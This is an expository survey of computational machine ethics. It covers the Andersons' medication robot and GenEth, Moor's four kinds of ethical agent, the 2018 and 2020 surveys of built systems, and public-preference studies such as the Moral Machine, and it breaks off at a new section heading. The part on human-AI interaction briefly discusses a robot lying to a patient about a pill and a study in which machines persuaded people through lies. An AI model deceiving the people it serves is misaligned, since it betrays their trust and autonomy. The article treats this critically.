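# Computational frameworks for ethical decisions by machines: dilemmas, single agents, groups and dealings with people

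## What machine ethics builds and how its research is divided

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build machines whose decisions take moral considerations into account. It deals with the machine's own conduct, unlike computer ethics, which studies how people ought to use computers. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, described the aim as ensuring that machines behave acceptably towards their users, "and perhaps other machines as well". Researchers have built systems ranging from logic programs to robots that hand out pills.

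Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, gave the medication task to Nao, a small humanoid robot. According to the trade news site AZoRobotics, when a patient refuses medicine, the robot backs off if missing a dose carries little risk, as with a painkiller. If the patient cannot manage without the drug, the robot might insist or report the refusal to a human overseer.

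### From perceptions to a verdict

The robot's choice is an ethical decision because of how the robot reaches it. A timer with two settings, one for painkillers and one for everything else, could produce much the same behaviour. The Andersons' slides, hosted by Internet2 (2017), show the parts of this process in a later version of the robot. It works from ten perceptions, among them "medication reminder time", "refused medication" and "ignored warning". It has six possible actions: charge its battery, remind the patient, engage him, warn him, notify someone, or look for another task. Each action has seven numbers, one for each of the robot's duties. A number is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The duties include keeping commitments, doing the patient good, preventing harm to him and respecting his autonomy.

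In one worked example, reminding scores +1 on keeping commitments and every other action scores −1. Warning loses one point on respect for autonomy, and notifying loses two. The machine then applies a principle to compare the actions' scores and picks reminding as its verdict, with the scores as its reasons.

In medicine, the scores depend largely on time. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes EthEl, an earlier system by the Andersons that monitors a patient's medication. An overseer enters when the dose is due, how much harm a missed dose could do, and how many hours it would take for the harm to reach its maximum. A patient's refusal to take a dose can therefore matter much more as the hours pass.

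*Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) defines an ethical dilemma as a situation where any available choice infringes some accepted ethical principle and yet a decision has to be made. The robot faces such a dilemma because insisting would infringe the patient's right to decide about his own body, while backing off would leave him to come to harm. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that declining to act has a moral side too, although some writers say that machines should stay out of such cases altogether. For example, a robot that switches itself off when the patient says no has, in effect, accepted the refusal.

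### What each ethical theory would have the robot look at

Philosophers usually sort theories of right action into three families, and each would have the robot attend to something different.

Consequentialist ethics judges an action by how good its outcomes are. The simplest version to program follows Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century idea. For each person affected, the program multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure by its duration and its probability, then adds up the results and chooses the action with the highest total. In an invented example, intensity runs from −2 to 2. Going without the painkiller means mild pain (−1) for half a day with probability 0.8, which comes to −0.4. Insisting makes the patient furious (−2) for a quarter of a day with certainty, which comes to −0.5, so the robot backs off. If the drug is instead a heart drug whose omission brings a 0.3 chance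 of ten very bad days (−2), backing off falls to −6 and the robot insists. This is roughly the behaviour of the Andersons' Nao, but the sum leaves out the patient's right to refuse. His refusal affects the total only through his anger, so if he were too meek to get angry, the robot would insist on the painkiller as well.

Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it respects duties, obligations and rights. A robot built this way would check whether the patient is competent and understands what he is refusing, and what it has promised the doctor. Rules are harder to program than they look. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that every exception has to go into the rule, which makes it extremely long, and that two rules may conflict, as respect for autonomy and prevention of harm do here, so someone has to rank them.

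Virtue ethics judges an action by whether it expresses moral character traits, such as honesty or courage. It would have the robot do what a kind and honest carer would do at this bedside, which might be to sit down and ask what is wrong with the pills. The approach is harder to apply to robots than to nurses, since it is unclear what a machine's character would consist of. Also, no single action shows that an agent has a virtue, because one would have to know why it acted.

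These labels describe justifications, which are hard to infer from behaviour or even from code. For example, a deontologist might accept the rule "never press a competent patient twice" on the grounds that patients have a right to be left alone, while a rule utilitarian might accept it on the grounds that having the rule increases overall well-being. Particularists, by contrast, hold that general principles are only rules of thumb and that the robot must judge each refusal in light of all its circumstances.

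### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor addressed what a machine needs to count as ethical in 2006, when he classified ethical agents into four kinds. He restated this classification, which later work often cites, in his 2009 article *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*.

An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and a pillbox with a beeper is another. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety, such as a cash machine that must pay out the right sum or a dispenser that locks after the prescribed dose. The timer with two settings belongs here, because its designer did all the moral thinking in advance. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety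 of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. The robot with seven duties is a modest attempt at one. A *full ethical agent*, such as a human nurse, can do this and also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will.

Moor recommended aiming for explicit agents, because he thought implicit ones were too little to settle for and full ones might never exist. He answered the objection that nothing without awareness can do ethics by arguing that a chess program also lacks awareness, yet plays good chess because it receives the information it needs and processes it well. His reply is adequate if the question is whether a machine can arrive at the right action and justify it, but it does not show that anyone could blame the machine for a wrong one. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing these two questions. Moor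 thought the most serious objection was that ethics depends on common-sense knowledge, which the computers of his day had very little of.

Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defined "agent", which leaves room to dispute whether an autopilot is one. They use the term "ethical machines" instead. Moor's scheme has lasted anyway, and Czyszczoń (2025) considered how useful it is to regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

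### The four areas of the 2018 survey

By 2018 there was enough technical work on machine ethics to need an overview. Yu and colleagues surveyed work from four leading AI conferences, AAAI, AAMAS (which specialises in systems of several agents), ECAI and IJCAI, and from well-known journals, and divided it into four areas. Taken in order, each area seems to supply something that the next one needs, though Yu and colleagues presented the four as a classification.

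Research in *Exploring ethical dilemmas* collects judgments about what a machine ought to do. The robot's programmers need such judgments before they can decide how it should respond to a refusal. GenEth, a program by the Andersons, gets them from ethicists. The Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, got them from the public by asking visitors whom a malfunctioning self-driving car should spare. According to the survey, 3 million people took part.

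*Individual ethical decision frameworks* turn judgments into a procedure that one agent can apply to its own actions or those of others. MoralDM, which Dehghani and colleagues built in 2008, combines moral rules with comparison to resolved cases. Its rules cover protected values, which people refuse to trade for any benefit. If "never force medicine on a competent adult" were such a value, no forecast of better health could outweigh it. Wu and Lin (2018) instead adjusted the rewards from which an agent learns, using records of human behaviour and assuming that most of it is ethical.

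*Collective ethical decision frameworks* apply when there is more than one view to satisfy. In a care home, for example, residents, relatives and staff will disagree about when to insist. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) fitted a model to each voter's answers in the Moral Machine and merged the models into one that decides new cases. Singh (2014) proposed letting everyone follow their own policy under shared norms, with roles that carry privileges and penalties. Greene and colleagues (2016) imagined a panel of agents, some judging by duties and others by consequences or virtues, with a voting method to combine their preferences.

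*Ethics in human-AI interaction* concerns how machines treat the people they deal with. Suppose the home has decided that the robot should press the patient about his heart drug. The robot could argue, plead or lie. Stock and colleagues (2016) tried all three on people facing an imaginary runaway trolley. They found that arguments and lies persuaded better than emotional appeals, and that participants were already strongly prejudiced against a machine persuader. A robot that gets the patient to take the pill by lying about its contents may have reached the right verdict and still have treated him badly. On the machine's side, Battaglino and Damiano (2015) describe an agent whose simulated shame lowers the priority of an action that violates its values.

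Of the twenty works in the survey's table, eight are about individual frameworks and only three are about exploring dilemmas, so the field had more ways to process moral judgments than to collect them.

Yu and colleagues cover the technical side of machine ethics to complement earlier surveys, which dealt mostly with psychological, social and legal questions. That division was reasonable, but it means that a robot could be examined in all four areas without anyone asking whether patients would accept being overruled by it, whether the law lets it report a refusal to a relative, or who answers for it if the patient dies. Leaving these questions out doesn't mean that others had settled them, and the survey lists who is responsible when things go wrong as a topic for future research.

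### The 2020 survey: 48 machines, sorted by how they work

Tolmeijer and colleagues, philosophers and computer scientists in Zürich, reviewed only machines that someone had built or described in enough detail to build. They searched eight databases, excluded work on the consequences of ethical AI, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines. They sorted each machine by ethical theory, non-technical choices and technique.

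About half of the machines use a single theory. The table of results lists fifteen systems as deontological, nine as consequentialist and two as particularist. None uses virtue ethics alone, reportedly because it deals with character traits, which are hard to turn into instructions. About a quarter of the papers combine theories. Roughly half of these give one theory priority, usually duties, and use outcomes to decide what the duties leave open. A little under a tenth of all the papers leave the choice of theory to whoever installs the system. Eight papers are labelled "ambiguous".

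The most useful non-technical choice is between top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design, a distinction from Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005). In *top-down* design, people write moral principles into the system. The designer of the pill robot would enter the duties and their ranking, and might make errors when translating them from prose into code. In *bottom-up* design, the system learns from examples, such as thousands of refusals, each labelled with what the robot should have done. It may learn the wrong rule, such as giving way to patients who shout. *Hybrid* design combines the two, perhaps with fixed duties and learned weights. Whether a design is hybrid is independent of whether the machine combines ethical theories. Most of the 48 papers are top-down, a little under a quarter are hybrid, and only about a tenth rely on learning alone. More than half report either an informal evaluation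 or none.

Several systems appear in both surveys, which makes it possible to set the two classifications side by side.

| System | Area in Yu and colleagues | Theory in Tolmeijer and colleagues | Design in Tolmeijer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEth | Exploring dilemmas | Deontological | Hybrid |
| MoralDM | Individual framework | Duties first, then outcomes | Top-down |
| Wu and Lin's reward adjustment | Individual framework | Ambiguous | Bottom-up |
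| Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system | Collective framework | Deontological | Bottom-up |

The last row is questionable, because Yu and colleagues describe the same voting system as picking the best possible outcome and so satisfying consequentialist ethics. Both readings are defensible, since the voters may have had rules in mind while the machine only ranks outcomes. The Zürich group had two philosophers and a computer scientist assess every paper, and they still could not agree on how to label four of them. The counts of theories are therefore best treated as approximate. The finding that nobody had built a machine on virtue ethics alone seems more reliable, because it does not depend on a few borderline cases.

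### Where the areas run together

The areas in the 2018 map also overlap. GenEth is classed under the exploration of dilemmas because it helps ethicists state a principle, but a principle that ranks actions provides most of a decision procedure. Anderson and Anderson reported in 2007 that, in a limited domain, a machine could abstract a principle from correct ethical judgments and then use it to guide its own behaviour. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) used a principle supported by cases to control an eldercare robot, first in simulation and then in reality. Their work covers both the experts' judgments and the robot's conduct. The voting system also spans two areas, since it uses the Moral Machine's data. The areas are better understood as tasks than as separate kinds of system.

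General-purpose language models are harder to fit into these divisions than work that overlaps several areas. A model asked whether the robot should insist will give a verdict, usually with reasons, although it has no separate component for ethics. By contrast, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives an agent that learns from rewards a distinct ethics module. The module derives obligations from rules that hold unless something defeats them, and ranks the obligations when the agent cannot meet them all. An engineer can open that module and read the rule about refusals. The older vocabulary still partly applies to language models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) sorts the ways of teaching them morality into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, and its bottom-up example is Delphi, a model that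 learned from 1.7 million annotations of everyday moral judgments. Moor's categories fit less well. An explicit agent is one whose moral premises somebody can find in its programming or reasoning, but when a language model writes out premises on request, this does not show that they produced its answer. The usual tests do not help much because, as *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) objects, they present a moral scenario and score the action the model picks without examining its chain of reasoning.

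## Deriving principles from experts' judgments

The principle that ranks the pill robot's actions comes from a program called GenEth. Ethicists say what should happen in particular cases, and a learning algorithm looks for a rule that reproduces their answers.

### Ross's duties and the first medical adviser

GenEth grew out of an attempt to repair a theory by the British philosopher W. D. Ross. He listed seven *prima facie* duties, obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them: keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, justice, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. Ross offered only intuition for settling conflicts between them. Anderson, Anderson and Armen objected in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006) that people could then justify whatever they wanted to do by declaring the convenient duty the strongest. Their remedy adapted John Rawls's method of reflective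 equilibrium, which goes back and forth between judgments about cases and general principles. In their version, ethicists judge the cases, a program derives a principle from their judgments, and the principle is tested on further cases. Awad, Levine and colleagues, including both Andersons, later proposed a computational form of reflective equilibrium as a framework for the wider field in *Computational ethics* (2022).

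The 2006 system, MedEthEx, handled a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the health worker must either try again to change his mind or accept his decision. Preventing harm and improving the patient's life each get a score from −2 to +2. Autonomy gets −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a decision that the worker doubts is fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting a fully autonomous one. In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic on long-standing religious grounds and will probably die without it. Accepting scores −2 on harm and +2 on autonomy. The experts judged that the worker should accept, because the decision is fully the patient's own. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of the 18 possible cases and reported that the resulting principle gave answers for the other 14. Only an ethicist could judge whether those answers were right.

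### Turning a case into numbers

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to any dilemma between two actions. A *feature* is an integer measuring how far something morally relevant, such as harm, is present in an action (positive) or absent from it (negative). Each feature has a corresponding *duty* to raise or lower it. The duty's score equals the feature's score, with the sign flipped if the duty is to lower it. An *action* is an ordered list (a tuple) of duty scores. A *case* is the better action's list minus the worse action's.

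The Andersons' worked example is about whether a car's automatic control should take over from the driver. In one case, the driver keeps drifting out of his lane with nothing ahead. Each option is scored on preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting his autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people, in that order. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving him alone scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicist prefers taking control, so the case is recorded as the first set of scores minus the second, (0, +2, −2, 0, 0). The Andersons entered six such cases.

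| Situation | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane | Leave him alone | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver drifts in and out of his lane | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | Leave him alone | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Driver brakes for a hay bale with a car close behind | Take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
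| Driver speeds greatly for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

### How the program finds a rule

GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a technique that learns logical rules from examples and counterexamples. Each case provides an example of one action being preferable to another, and swapping the two actions gives a counterexample. The program searches for a principle that holds for every example and no counterexample. The principle is a set of clauses, each setting minimum values for the differences, and an action is preferable if it satisfies at least one clause.

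The search begins with a principle so lax that every action counts as preferable to every other. The first case needs only three features, and its differences are (0, 0, +2), or (0, 0, −2) when swapped. The program raises the minimum for autonomy from −2 to −1, which shuts out the swapped case, and stops. The drifting driver breaks this rule, because there the better action is two points worse on autonomy. The program therefore adds a clause that asks only for a lane difference of at least 1, and tightens the autonomy clause by requiring a lane difference of at least −1 as well. The drive to hospital already fits, although the ethicist has to add speed and harm to describe it. After six cases, one action is preferable to another if the difference between them is

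- at least 1 on staying in lane, or
- at least 1 on preventing collisions, or
- at least 1 on preventing harm, or
- at least 1 on keeping to the speed limit and at least −1 on preventing harm, or
- at least −1 on lane, autonomy, speed and harm alike.

The ethicist doesn't need to know all the features in advance. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction. If both verdicts are right, either the description lacks a feature or the scale is too coarse. To handle the hay bale case, for instance, the ethicist had to widen the scale for harm from ±1 to ±2.

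The Andersons say that a principle from so few cases can't cover everything a driving system would face. It fails even in a basic case, where a car can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane. The clause on harm makes swerving preferable and the clause on lanes makes staying put preferable, so the principle ranks the two actions as equal. Someone can fix this by entering the case and letting the program revise the principle, but they have to think of the case first. GenEth's help function suggests what type of case might refine the principle further.

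### Why the cases do not settle the rule

A smaller example shows how much the ethicists' answers leave undecided. In it, the pill robot has two duties, preventing harm and respecting autonomy, and two possible actions, notifying a doctor and accepting the patient's refusal. In case 1, the duty scores for notifying minus those for accepting are (+4, −2), and the ethicists prefer notifying. In case 2, the differences are (+2, −2), and they prefer accepting. A third patient's case lies between these two, at (+3, −2).

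Each rule in the table has two clauses and fits both of the experts' verdicts.

| An action is preferable if its harm-prevention difference is... | Verdict at (+3, −2) |
|---|---|
| at least 3, or at least −2 with an autonomy difference of at least 2 | Notify |
| at least 4, or at least −2 with an autonomy difference of at least 2 | Neither is preferable |
| at least 4, or at least −3 with an autonomy difference of at least 2 | Accept |
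| at least 3, or at least −3 with an autonomy difference of at least −1 | Each is preferable to the other, a tie |

In the top row, the difference for notifying is +3 on harm prevention, which meets the minimum of 3. For accepting, the signs flip to (−3, +2), and −3 falls short of both minimums. If the minimum were 4 instead of 3, notifying would fail too, and the robot would have no verdict. GenEth, which raises each minimum as little as it can, would probably produce the bottom row. Of the four answers, a tie best reflects the lack of expert judgments about this patient, but the robot still has to do something.

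Numerical weights would leave the same gap. The two verdicts require autonomy to weigh more than harm prevention but less than twice as much. The robot notifies the doctor about the new patient if the ratio of autonomy's weight to harm prevention's is below 1.5, and accepts the refusal if it is above. Judging more cases would narrow the range, but the number of possible cases grows quickly with the number of duties. In the driving example, the ethicist had judged six cases, while the scales allow 18,225 combinations of differences, about half of them mirror images of the rest.

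The Andersons rejected weights for a different reason. They report a formal proof, from their earlier medical work, that simple linear weights can't capture how duties interact. The driving cases don't support this, because weights of 2 for lane and harm and 1 for everything else reproduce all six verdicts. Their argument that learned principles make decisions easier to explain is stronger. When a system acts on a learned principle, an engineer can find the clause that decided the action and the cases that clause came from. A relative who asks why the robot called the doctor could then hear about a similar case in which ethicists thought this was right.

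### The comparison with ethicists

To test the principles, the Andersons devised what they call an Ethical Turing Test, based on Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. They asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients about medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the system's. All five ethicists agreed with the system on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

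These figures somewhat overstate the system's performance. About 60% of the questions were cases the program had trained on, so it was almost certain to give the answers it had been taught. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, and he agreed with the program every time. Without him, the agreement rate is 95 out of 112, or about 85%, and the most sceptical ethicist agreed on 75%. With two actions to choose from, guessing would match about half the time. The Andersons thought they could raise the score by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That might remove misunderstandings, but it would also steer respondents towards the features the project had already picked. The result is reasonable evidence that the principles aren't eccentric, but much weaker evidence of how well they handle new cases.

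### Whose judgments, and about what

The MedEthEx team drew on the published views of Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and on the opinions of its own ethicist, which it wrote "reflect a general consensus". Another team might have chosen other experts. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023), which compared advice from a chatbot and a philosopher, used a panel of academics and clergy. A panel that included clergy could well judge the man who refuses antibiotics on religious grounds differently from a panel of secular bioethicists, and GenEth would learn a principle equally well from either panel's judgments.

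People also make much of the moral judgment before any learning starts. In MedEthEx, a decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands his situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear. Whoever enters +2 rather than +1 for a frightened, dying patient has decided that his fear is not irrational, and the algorithm uses that number without checking it. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, which presents a later medical adviser for a broader range of dilemmas, likewise describes expressing beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy in a form an algorithm can use as difficult.

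A deeper objection comes from particularists, who took inspiration from Aristotle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*. They deny that a moral consideration always counts in the same direction, as a feature does in GenEth, where more respect for autonomy is always better, other things being equal. The Andersons can reply that the ethicist may add a feature whenever a case doesn't fit. This works in a narrow domain, but if every awkward case needed its own feature, the principle would become a list of cases.

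The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. GenEth can at least show whether the disputants see different features, give them different degrees or weigh them differently. The journal version, *GenEth* (2018), keeps the premise that consensus is likely in many of the areas where people will deploy autonomous systems. The Andersons' own results make this premise look shakier than they suggest. They chose medicine in 2006 partly because they thought biomedical ethicists agreed more than other applied ethicists did. Yet in the 2014 test, the most contested domain was whether to try again with a patient who refuses treatment, the same dilemma that MedEthEx handled. The Andersons answered that a system would be less likely to work in such a sensitive area. But some patients will refuse pills from a robot whether or not ethicists agree on how it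 should respond, so its builders need a default for contested cases, such as calling a human.

### ApplE: writing down the whole event

A list of duty scores leaves out who acted and why. In *ApplE*, Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2025) tried to include this information by building an ontology of applied ethics, a formal vocabulary of classes and relations that a program can query and reason over. One module contains ethical theories and principles. The other describes the event, including the agent, the agent's role and intention, the people affected and the consequences. An applied ethicist outlined the classes, engineers coded them, and the ethicist then helped model a test case.

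The case involves a doctor who prescribes thirty tablets of the opioid OxyContin to a teenager after dental surgery. He wants to spare the patient repeat visits, but he breaches policy and doesn't fully understand how addictive the drug is. The patient becomes addicted. ApplE's rule multiplies the scores for a consequence's severity, utility and duration, then adds scores for the agent's intention, a principle violated and a principle upheld. If the total is below zero, the action counts as morally wrong. With invented numbers, the addiction might score 3 × −1 × 3 = −9. Adding a good intention (+1), a violated principle (−1) and an upheld one (+1) gives −8, so the doctor's action counts as wrong.

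As printed, the rule applies to one consequence at a time, so one sufficiently bad outcome makes an action wrong, however many good outcomes come with it. This causes no problem here, but it would make most major surgery that goes badly count as wrong. The match with the expected verdict is also less impressive than it looks, because the written scenario already states that the doctor was at fault. Aijaz and colleagues checked that the ontology was logically consistent and that test queries returned the expected answers, but unlike the Andersons, they did not compare their system's verdicts with those of outside ethicists. They call the verdicts indicative. An action counts as morally grey only if its good and bad sides balance and the intention is neutral, which they concede may be too rigid. They expect the rules to work best when a case leans clearly one way, and for harder dilemmas they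 suggest adding a learning model or a program that reasons from past cases.

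## Surveying the public's judgments

GenEth learns its principles from a few ethicists, who may not speak for the people who have to live with the machine. Surveys put the dilemmas to the public instead. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) argued in *The Moral Machine experiment* that even if ethicists agreed on how self-driving cars should handle dilemmas, their work would be useless if citizens disagreed and refused to use the cars. This argument is about acceptance, and the public can accept something wrong, but it is still a good reason to find out what people think before anyone writes the rules.

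### Ways of asking

Researchers can ask people to rate a policy on a scale, divide points among several policies, or choose the morally preferable of two options, which is called a pairwise comparison. Ratings are simple, but a respondent can give full marks both to saving more people and to saving children without revealing which they would give up, whereas a pairwise comparison makes them choose. When the options differ in several ways at once, researchers can use a statistical technique, conjoint analysis, to estimate how much each difference affects the choices. They can also fit a preference model, a formula that predicts what a person would choose in new cases. All these methods collect *stated* preferences, which are answers about imagined cases.

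### Cars for other people

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016, describes six online surveys about cars that can save pedestrians only by killing their own passengers. The respondents were US residents who earned 25 cents each on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They gave ratings of up to 100.

| Survey | Respondents | Task | Result |
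|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Choose between sacrificing one passenger and killing ten pedestrians | 76% thought the sacrifice more moral |
| 2 | 451 | Judge the sacrifice when it saves 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved for one pedestrian, and more did as the number rose |
| 3 | 259 | Rate the likelihood of buying each type of car, imagining a relative on board | Median 50 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
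| 4 | 267 | Divide 100 points among types of car | A car that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a purchase |
| 5 | 376 | Rate a law that enforces the sacrifice | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Rate the likelihood of buying a car with and without such regulation | Median 21 with it, 59 without |

Respondents thus approved of cars that minimise deaths and wanted other people to have them, but would rather not ride in one. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, yet each person is tempted to pick a car that protects its own passengers. Governments often solve such problems with regulation, such as requiring children to be vaccinated before they start school, but the last two surveys suggest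 that regulating these cars could backfire by putting buyers off a safer technology.

A law requiring self-driving cars to minimise deaths in dilemmas could lead to more deaths if it delayed the switch to those cars. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, self-driving cars would kill 100, and the law would save five more people a year. If it delayed the switch by one year, 900 more people would die, and the law would take 180 years to save that many.

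The inference from the survey to the delay is weak. Respondents were rating a product they could not yet buy, and even the self-protective car scored only 50. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap reflected opinion at the start of a public debate and might not last. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) likewise cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys. The finding that people judge a policy differently as citizens and as buyers seems more reliable than any sales forecast, since it appeared in two surveys that asked about it in different ways.

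### The Moral Machine

Awad and colleagues launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016. On each screen, a self-driving car can stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and users click on the outcome they prefer. The researchers analysed 39.61 million decisions made up to December 2017 by 2.3 million users in 233 countries and territories.

The dilemmas vary nine factors. Six describe the characters: humans or pets, more or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. The other three describe the situation: whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them. A session has 13 dilemmas. Two focus on each of the six character factors, and one is entirely random. The program sets the three situational factors at random in each dilemma,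 so the young are jaywalking about as often as the old, and a preference for sparing the law-abiding cannot be mistaken for a preference about age. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, including a doctor, a pregnant woman, a homeless person and a criminal.

For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated an *average marginal component effect*. This is the probability that users spare characters with one attribute minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite one, averaged over everything else in the scenes. The strongest effects favoured humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old (0.49). Weaker but clear effects favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

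The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their nine effects, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. The Southern cluster also showed a weaker preference for humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women. These differences between clusters were of degree, and differences between individuals mattered less. Among the 492,921 users in the demographic analysis, none of six characteristics, such as religiosity or income, split people into groups with opposite preferences.

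### What the effect measure counts

Suppose 1,000 people each judge one dilemma between a young group and an old one, and 740 spare the young. The effect is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, close to the real figure for age. Populations with quite different views can produce the same count, so we can't conclude from it that about three quarters of people want cars to favour the young.

| View | People | Spare the young | Spare the old |
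|---|---|---|---|
| Wants equal treatment and splits evenly | 480 | 240 | 240 |
| Wants cars to consider age | 520 | 500 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 | 260 |

Here only half the people want cars to favour the young, and nearly as many don't want age to count at all. The forced choice hides this second group because they have to pick an option. The effect would also be 0.48 if all 1,000 people leaned towards the young but each chose the old about a quarter of the time. The effect measures how often a feature tips a choice, not how many people would support a rule based on that feature.

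### Offering equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether people would choose equal treatment if it were an option. They split 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. The first group had to say, for instance, whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. The second could also answer that cars should treat both equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while in the second, 97.9% chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the second group's most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

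In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues from the Moral Machine team argue that the wording favoured this result, because the first two options contain the word "kill" and the third doesn't. Someone could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection in a second study of 843 people, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The new wording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender, and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status.

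The reply also pointed out that Moral Machine users who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing, and said that the effect of age would have disappeared if millions had done so. It would have disappeared only if nearly everyone had ignored age. In the example above, 480 out of 1,000 people ignore age, which lowers the effect from 0.92 among the others to 0.48 overall.

Better evidence came from a page of sliders that the website offered after a session. Users could set how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the most common position was the midpoint for gender, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians against passengers, but not for species, number, age and obeying the law. The one clear reversal was on social status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment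 on the slider. The sliders avoid the loaded wording, but each one started at an estimate of the user's preference based on earlier choices, which may have influenced where the user left it. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only sliders that users had moved, but those had also started at the estimates.

Together, the two sides' data suggest that most people don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or status. They differ on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equality, while the slider responses leaned towards the young. Germany's official guidelines of 2017 had already rejected distinctions based on age.

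### Who answered, and about what

The Moral Machine's users chose to visit it, and most were men, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population on gender, age, income and education, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference between pedestrians and passengers. Bigman and Gray's forced-choice group also gave closely matching results, with samples roughly representative of the US and British populations. Self-selection therefore probably did little to distort the main effects in those two countries. The country comparisons are less secure. A country with 101 respondents counted as much in the clustering as one with 448,125, and people who play an English- or Spanish-language web game in a poor country may differ a lot from the rest of its population. Awad and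 colleagues defend the clusters by noting that they resemble cultural groupings already known from other surveys.

A further objection is that the surveys presented outcomes as certain, whereas real cars estimate who might die and may mistake a short adult for a child. Bonnefon and colleagues gave the example of a car that can swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle, whose rider is less likely to survive a crash than the car's passenger. If the passenger's risk of death were 10% and the rider's 60%, swerving would minimise expected deaths. Only 23% of respondents in the second survey approved of killing one passenger to save one pedestrian, but that doesn't show what they would think of a 10% risk. Both teams acknowledged this limitation, and the Moral Machine's designers said adding uncertainty would have made the project unmanageable.

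Yu and colleagues noted in their survey that self-reported preferences often match actual behaviour poorly. The Moral Machine team replied that stated preferences are all anyone can collect if the ethics of self-driving cars are to be settled before the cars go on sale. Simulators offer a partial check. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), people who drove a virtual car towards groups of human-like figures mostly spared the larger group, and other variables had limited influence. This supports the survey finding that people prefer to save more lives, although nobody in a simulator is in danger. It is also unclear whether behaviour would be a better guide than stated preferences. People discriminate in ways they would condemn if asked, and they might reasonably want a machine to follow their principles instead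 of their habits.

### Asking the same person again

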